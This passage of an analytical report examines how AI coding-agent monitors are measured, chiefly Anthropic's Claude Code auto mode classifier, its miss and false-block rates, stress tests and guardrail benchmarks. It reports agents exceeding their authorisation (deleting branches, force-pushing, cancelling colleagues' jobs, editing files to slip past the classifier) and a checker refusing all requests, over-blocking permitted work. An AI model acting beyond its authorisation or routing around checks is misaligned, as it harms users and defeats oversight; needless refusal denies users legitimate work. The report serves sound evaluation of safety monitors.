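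The largest gap between the two scores was Nemotron's in the word-limit task, where it scored 0.08 for intervention and 0.31 for reward intent. Nemotron exceeded the limit in almost every run, so one of the two true negative rates in its intervention score must have been based on very few runs. The monitor probably flagged most of those runs, which would lower the intervention score even though the model did have the wrong reward.

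The choice of score also affects how well a remedy appears to work. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the reward favoured, then added the inferred description to the prompts during training. This improved one monitorability score by an average of 24 points and the other by 42.

The reward-intent label is certain, but it records how the researchers trained a model, not what the model was aiming for in a particular run. After a single training step with the wrong reward, a model would behave almost exactly as before, yet all its runs would count as positives. A monitor that found nothing suspicious in them would have a true positive rate of 0.

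## Checking a coding agent's actions against what its user asked for

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands. Some commands cannot be undone, such as those that delete or publish data. Before such a command runs, an observer needs to know whether the user would want it, regardless of the agent's motive.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped paying attention to them. Users could also turn the requests off, which left them with no protection. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a middle option called auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. New interactive sessions now start in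 this mode by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The positive class is "dangerous", meaning a risky action the user has not authorised. A false negative lets such an action run, and a false positive blocks an action the user wanted.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, so that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It may misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases, so the classifier doesn't need to identify the reason. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

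### Which actions the classifier checks

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading files, searching text, navigating code | None |
| Actions that a narrow user rule allows, such as running a code formatter | None |
| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | None, because the user can review the changes later |
| Shell commands, web requests, external tools, file changes outside the project, handing work to other agents | Classifier |

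Auto mode suspends broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because an agent could use them to run almost anything without a check.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, a second stage reviews the same information and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower, more expensive second stage is needed only occasionally.

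Both stages check the action against more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. They must assess what a command would do rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the contents of the script. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

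In an example that Anthropic adapted from its log of incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project that can exist on both the user's computer and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

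### What the classifier can read

The classifier judges the deletion from the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands, such as the list of branches.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. It removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

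Anthropic also tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse on overeager actions. With only the commands, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore help the classifier allow legitimate actions, but can also lead it to allow dangerous ones.

Leaving out the results can also hide the agent's errors. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

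When the main agent delegates work to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so even a task that no user asked for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts and reviews the helper's actions when it finishes.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took while working for Anthropic employees
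- 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending private files to an outside website or putting a password in a web address, many of them disguised

| | FPR, real actions | FNR, overeager actions | FNR, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage runs only on actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't correct a miss. Its own error rates can be calculated from the table. Out of 10,000 benign actions, the fast filter flags 850 and the reasoning stage still blocks 40, so it releases about 95% of those flagged. Out of 1,000 overeager actions, the fast filter would flag 934 and the reasoning stage would still block 830, so it would wrongly release about 11% of those flagged. For synthetic leaks, it wrongly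 releases about 4% of those flagged.

The reasoning stage is good at telling the two kinds of action apart. The ratio of TPR to FPR, which limits precision when positives are rare, rises from 11 for the fast filter alone to about 208 for both stages together. But the reasoning stage also accounts for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate on overeager actions.

### What 52 cases can show

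Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 overeager actions the classifier missed, but 9 out of 52 rounds to 17%. The fast filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.

If the classifier missed 9 of 52, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30% for its true miss rate.

The rates from the larger sets are more precise, with intervals of 4.4% to 7.3% for the miss rate on synthetic leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for the FPR. The classifier's higher miss rate on overeager actions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling the overeager actions and the leaks would give a miss rate of about 6%, but only because there are nineteen times as many leaks.

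Confidence intervals don't account for how Anthropic collected the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

Medical researchers face a related problem called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan:

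| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Likely cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%. The last column is based on the assumption that those people are typical of their groups. If they are, the scan caught only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

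The parallel isn't exact, because the 52 cases depended on what people noticed, not on the classifier's answers. But the effect would be similar if the dangers people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch. If there were another 52 dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier would have missed half of them, its overall miss rate would be 35 out of 104, or 34%.

Some dangers are especially likely to go unnoticed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One was supposed to deploy a project but also overwrote some of its source code. The other was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. Neither side effect was obvious from the command. People could also overlook damage to someone else's system, or damage from a series of steps that each look harmless. The 52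 cases probably include no agents deliberately pursuing their own goals, since Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to tune the fast filter and compare versions of the classifier, so the published rates may be better than the classifier would achieve on new cases.

### How many blocks are correct

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common dangerous actions are. The table applies the published rates to one million actions.

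| Base rate | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Benign, blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

That 17% of blocks are correct in the middle row, the same figure as the miss rate, is a coincidence.

Anthropic has not published a base rate, and other figures are only rough guides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the user may well have wanted that email sent. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that an OpenAI monitor had raised moderate-severity alerts in about 1,000 of tens of millions of internal coding sessions, or at most about 1 in 10,000. Many of those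 alerts came from deliberate tests. The OpenAI figure also counts sessions rather than individual actions, and it excludes any dangerous behaviour that the monitor missed.

If the 10,000 real actions were a random sample, they give a rough upper limit on how common dangerous actions are when Anthropic's own employees use the agent. The classifier blocked about 40 of them. Even if every block was correct and the classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions, the sample would have contained only about 48 dangerous actions, or roughly 1 in 200.

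The published FPR may also be slightly too high. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were benign. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten of them would have been dangerous, and the classifier would have correctly blocked eight. The real FPR would then be 0.3%, and 21% of blocks would be correct.

An FPR also depends on which actions the evaluator counts. OpenAI has a similar checker, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. It approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed, but the approval rate was 99.93% when OpenAI included actions that didn't need a review. The share refused was therefore 0.9% or 0.07%, depending on which actions are counted. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions included any that would normally skip the classifier.

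### What each kind of error costs

In many security systems, alarms with a precision of 2% would be useless. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, expected a computer network's security officer to ignore intrusion alarms if so few were real.

Auto mode avoids this problem because the agent handles most blocks without involving a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds a safer approach, so a false block usually leads to a single retry.

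False blocks cause little disruption only while they are rare. In the March 2026 design, three blocks in a row or 20 in a session stopped the agent and brought in the user. If no user was available, the session ended. With an FPR of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 benign actions on average, compared with about 235 with the fast filter alone.

A miss can do much more harm. Restoring a backup may repair the damage, but nobody can recover a deleted database that had no backup or make confidential data private again after others have copied it.

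A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a false block wastes one minute, and running the classifier costs nothing. If a miss costs *M* minutes, the expected cost per 1,000 actions is:

- *M* minutes with no checks
- 85 + 0.066*M* minutes with the fast filter alone
- 4 + 0.17*M* minutes with both stages

| Cost of one miss | No checks | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
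|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 86 | 6 |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1,000 | 151 | 174 |
| 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) | 10,000 | 745 | 1,704 |

Using both stages is better than having no checks if a miss wastes more than about five minutes. Using the fast filter alone wastes less time overall than using both stages if a miss wastes more than about 13 hours. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, these break-even points rise to about 48 minutes and 130 hours.

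The calculation favours the fast filter too much, because it leaves out the time taken by bringing in the user every 235 actions or so. It also depends on the 17% miss rate with both stages, which is uncertain. If the true rate is 30%, the expected time lost in the middle row rises from 174 minutes to about 300.

The balance can differ between kinds of action, and it makes sense to block more readily when a mistake would do serious harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company has since put leaks of code and passwords in a category that the classifier should never approve. Users who want to send such data have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

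### Misreading the user's consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes to a project. The classifier counted this instruction as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before, and the classifier counted that as approval for the new action.

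The classifier had already recognised the commands as dangerous, so teaching it more about dangerous commands would not prevent these errors. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but did not find a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Interpreting consent more strictly would catch more overeager actions but also block more actions that users wanted, since some people who ask an agent to clean up a pull request do expect a force-push.

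According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Saying "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action.

Users often don't state their limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions by three coding agents broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands.

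### When a miss rate of 17% is acceptable

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all the checks, because it blocks most of the overeager actions that would then run. It says auto mode may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The earlier assumptions give a rough idea of when careful review is worthwhile. Suppose a perfect reviewer spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 actions, or 167 minutes in total. With auto mode, the expected loss is 4 minutes plus 17% of the time lost to a miss, so the reviewer saves time only if a miss loses more than about 16 hours. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 160 hours.

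Real reviewers are not perfect. In a later experiment by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a dangerous command. The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous. A reviewer who missed 17% of dangerous actions would be no safer than auto mode and would spend 167 minutes to save 4 minutes of retries.

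## How the test set changes the measured error rates

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode on 52 overeager actions by its coding agent. Other tests have found miss rates of 11%, 54% and 81%. In every test, a positive is an action that auto mode should block, but the testers collected their cases in different ways and used different rules to decide which actions should be blocked.

### The April 2026 stress test

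Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, delete stored files or branches, or restart services. The requests varied in how directly they were worded, how many targets they covered and whether they concerned development or production systems. Everything ran in isolated containers with simulated tools.

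A fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and system to determine which targets the agent was allowed to touch. For example, the request "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. A language model compared each of the agent's 253 state-changing actions with the list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with 44.

The positive class is "out of scope". The paper's figures give this outcome table:

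| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 91 |
| Out of scope, never checked | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| Within scope, checked by the classifier | 22 | 47 | 69 |
| Within scope, never checked | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode as a whole missed 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions, a false negative rate (FNR) of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 19.8%. For the actions that the classifier checked, the FNR was 70.3% and the FPR was 31.9%.

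The 93 unchecked actions were edits to files in the project folder, which skip the classifier. In this test, some of those files were the records of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the record instead. Edits that skip the classifier always go through, which counts as a miss if the edit is out of scope and a correct decision if it is permitted, so these edits raised the FNR and lowered the FPR. According to *Shall We Approve?*, such edits still skipped the classifier in October 2026.

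The totals suggest that auto mode could not tell the two kinds of action apart at all, since it blocked 19% of the out-of-scope actions and 20% of the permitted ones. The results for each task are less uniform:

| Task | Out of scope: blocked / allowed | Within scope: blocked / allowed | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 / 17 | 6 / 51 | 53% | 11% |
| Deleting stored files | 6 / 78 | 1 / 3 | 93% | 25% |
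| Deleting branches | 5 / 17 | 2 / 8 | 77% | 20% |
| Restarting services | 1 / 3 | 13 / 27 | 75% | 33% |

Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. In the other three tasks combined, auto mode blocked 36% of out-of-scope actions and 20% of permitted ones, so it had some ability to distinguish them. (The paper's text gives an FPR of 29.5% for restarting services, which is 13 divided by all 44 actions rather than by the 40 permitted ones.)

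Auto mode was stricter when the request concerned production systems. Its FNR fell from 88% to 75%, but its FPR rose from 9% to 35%. This looks more like a lower threshold than better recognition. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no checks.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be correct

The two miss rates describe different sets of actions.

| | Anthropic's test | Stress test |
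|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Real sessions in which an employee refused or flagged an action | 128 invented requests |
| Unit | 52 selected actions | Every attempt to change something, including retries |
| Rule for labelling an action dangerous | Someone thought the agent had gone too far | The target broke a fixed rule about ticket, owner or system |
| Actions that count | Actions given to the classifier | Those actions and the file edits that skipped it |

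Leaving out the file edits narrows the gap between the two rates by 11 percentage points, from 64 to 53. The labelling rule probably explains much of the rest. Some users wrote "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the rule still permitted the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs. The classifier could not infer this limit from the request.

Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke unstated rules. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). The checkers can't be ranked by these figures, because each one judged its own agent's actions.

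The researchers then added the missing limits to each request and gave the checkers the same actions again. For example, one addition let the agent delete only development files belonging to a named user and a named part of the project.

| Checker | FNR, original request | FNR, limits stated | FPR, original request | FPR, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
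| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's FNR for the original requests is 67% here, not 54%, because its checker didn't always give the same answer. In three rounds with the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The 8% rate is also imprecise, since it is based on 2 misses out of 24. Its 95% confidence interval is 2% to 26%, which includes Anthropic's 17%.

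Stating the limits had an even larger effect on the agents. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user might forget one.

A checker that knows the limits also needs to see the results of earlier commands, because a job's owner may appear only there. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues gave ten configurations of language models the stated limits. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them.

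### The case for each test

Anthropic's test uses real actions but leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. The stress test avoids this problem because Ji and colleagues compared every change with a list of permitted targets they had drawn up in advance. The stress test also concentrates on vague requests, a known weakness of the classifier.

The main objection to the stress test is that it penalises a checker for not applying a rule that nobody had stated. A defender could reply that users would be just as unhappy to find that the agent had cancelled a colleague's jobs. Auto mode also treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised, so if the agent decides that "the stale jobs" include a colleague's, the classifier can block the command and make the agent ask.

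The test may overstate how often agents can do damage by editing files, because editing a local record would not usually delete data held by an outside storage service. But some real projects control live systems through settings kept in local files.

Neither test shows what miss rate a particular user should expect, because that depends on the mix of dangerous actions in the user's work. If a quarter of them resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled those in Anthropic's test, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 × 81% + 0.75 × 17%, or 33%. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their results to ordinary use.

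Adversarial tests, in which people search for actions that a classifier will miss, can expose its weaknesses but do not measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

### People and auto mode judging the same commands

An 81% miss rate may still be an improvement if people reviewing the same actions would miss even more. Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers in August 2026, but the dangers in it were much more obvious than those in the stress test.

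A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

Anthropic reported the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

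| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People had a TPR of 13.6%, and auto mode had a TPR of 89.0%. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have caught 943, six more than auto mode alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, which suggests that both tended to overlook the same commands.

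The study gives no matching false positive rates, so auto mode's higher TPR could reflect a greater tendency to block actions of any kind, but other figures suggest this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. If nearly all those requests are safe, people wrongly refuse at most about 3% of safe actions. Auto mode's FPR in Anthropic's March test was 0.4%. Auto mode therefore seems to do better on both kinds of error, but the figures come from different people, actions and versions of the classifier. A direct comparison would also have recorded how people and auto mode judged the safe commands in the same sessions.

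The setting may have made people less careful. The testers had nothing to lose because the projects were not their own. They knew that someone was evaluating them, although not for what, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. On the other hand, many developers see far more approval requests than the testers did, and the testers became less attentive as requests accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's blocking rate did not change with session length.

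The choice of commands also favoured auto mode. In March, its main weakness was misreading the user's consent, which clearly dangerous commands are unlikely to test. This study's 11% miss rate therefore doesn't show that the classifier had improved since March, when it missed 17%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real work, where users had something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity rating of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

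Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. With auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference could come from which sessions were flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 100,000 with auto mode, and 63 in each group contain serious harm. If the safety system flags those 63 and 937 harmless sessions in the manual approval group, the share is 63 / 1,000, or 6.3%. If it flags those 63 and 2,562 harmless sessions in the auto mode group, the share is 63 / 2,625, or 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both groups.

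Users also chose how to approve actions, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, someone changing a live database may prefer to approve each step, which would make serious harm more common with manual approval even if auto mode were no safer. To separate the effect of the mode from that of the work, Anthropic could assign users to one of the two modes at random and review a random sample of all their sessions. An advantage of the comparison over the study with paid testers is that it measures harm in real work rather than responses to an artificial prompt.

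### Changing only the permission

A checker can do well on many tests by learning which kinds of action are usually forbidden. Suppose a test consists of 100 forbidden deletions and 100 permitted searches. A checker that blocks every deletion has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 on this test, but it would also block a deletion the user had asked for.

*AuthorizationPairs*, a benchmark from October 2026, is designed to reveal this failure. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the operation and the policy stay the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund may be allowed while an employee has the authority to issue it, and forbidden once a manager has withdrawn that authority. Each scenario has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones. Three security specialists labelled all 200 versions and agreed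 unanimously on 186.

The researchers used 40 of the scenarios to test eight guardrails, which are programs that approve or block an agent's actions. The table shows six of the guardrails. The last column is a count based on the paper's results for each scenario.

| Guardrail | Single decisions correct, of 160 | Scenarios with all four versions correct, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 160 | 40 |
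| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 160 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 139 | 25 |
| NeMo self-check | 138 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian | 132 | 20 |
| Qwen3Guard | 88 | 3 |

The other two guardrails, Nemotron and PolicyGuard, sometimes gave no usable answer and got all four versions right in two scenarios and none.

Qwen3.5-9B was right in 87% of single decisions, but it judged all four versions of a scenario correctly in only 63% of scenarios. Qwen3Guard approved all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It was therefore right in 55% of single decisions, little better than the 50% it would have scored by approving everything.

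A second part of the benchmark uses 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, which decides who may see or change what. It includes 24 pairs in which the policy and the request are the same but one version is permitted and the other is forbidden. Unlike in the written scenarios, other details may also differ within a pair. For the FNR and FPR in the table, "forbidden" is the positive class and a missing answer counts as a block.

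| Guardrail | Single decisions correct | FNR | FPR | Both members correct, of 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 23 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 58.3% | 14.5% | 4 |
| A guardrail that approves everything | 63.1% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Qwen3.5-9B got both members right in four pairs. It would have done so in about 12 if it had been right 69.4% of the time on each member independently. The model approved about three quarters of all requests, and most requests were permitted. Its tendency to approve therefore gave it a respectable score on single decisions, but approving both members of a pair gets one right and the other wrong.

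Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the same effect in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, which tests systems that interpret the columns of medical datasets. Their control, a program that always repeated its first answer, was right on every original case but got none of the pairs right once the researchers had changed the evidence that determined the answer.

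Separate error rates are still needed alongside pairs, because the number of correct pairs doesn't show which kind of mistake a guardrail makes. Qwen3.5-27B's only miss was to let someone view a folder because he owned a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard made many more false blocks, such as refusing to show an employee an expense claim she had submitted. Requiring both guardrails to approve each request would have prevented the one miss but blocked another 171 permitted requests. With this mix of requests, that would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than 171 times as much damage as a false block.

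### Blocks that are not judgements

A low miss rate can also come from a checker that fails to answer, if the system blocks an action whenever it receives no verdict. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to explain its decisions in a structured format. In one run, it approved none of the 80 forbidden requests, for an FNR of 0, but the system blocked 58 of them only because it couldn't read the model's answer. The same problem affected permitted requests, and only 10 of 80 went through. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, it still approved none of the forbidden requests but approved 71 of the permitted ones.

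Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the model behind Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the new model was no better at recognising out-of-scope actions. It refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

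### Judging the act or the authorisation

Qwen3Guard did badly on *AuthorizationPairs* partly because its designers built it to check text against a fixed list of harmful content, and a refund is not harmful content whether or not anyone has authorised it. A label based only on the act would be the same for all four versions of a scenario.

*AgentDoG2* (2026), which presents a family of guardrails from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses labels that are closer to this approach but take some account of permission. It labels an agent's whole run unsafe if any step is unsafe. The label depends on what the agent did, not on the risks it met, so a run is safe if the agent refuses to follow a malicious instruction that an attacker planted. But unsafe behaviour includes exceeding a permission or relying on an outdated one, so the same command can be safe in one run and unsafe in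 another.

Using one label for a whole run raises the base rate as well as the false positive rate. Runs in the paper's new benchmark, *ATBench-Pro*, contain an average of 49 tool calls, so even if each call independently had only a 1% chance of being unsafe, 39% of runs of that length would be unsafe. Accuracy is again misleading, as a larger version of Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of 59.6% on the benchmark but an F1 of 0.0, so it identified practically none of the unsafe runs.

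Suppose a coding agent tries to delete 100 databases, and users asked for 60 of the deletions. A checker blocks 30 of the 40 deletions that nobody asked for and 5 of the 60 that users asked for. If only unauthorised deletions count as dangerous, the checker has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.08. If every deletion counts as dangerous, the same decisions give a TPR of 0.35, and the FPR is undefined because there are no negatives.

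Auto mode's decisions depend heavily on who gave the instruction. *Ajar* (2026) put instructions to make particular tool calls in the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, and auto mode blocked some of the calls. It allowed every call when the same instructions came in the user's message. Any harmful call among those it allowed counts as a miss if the labels judge only the act, but if the labels depend on authorisation, auto mode was right to allow the call as long as the user had the authority to request it.
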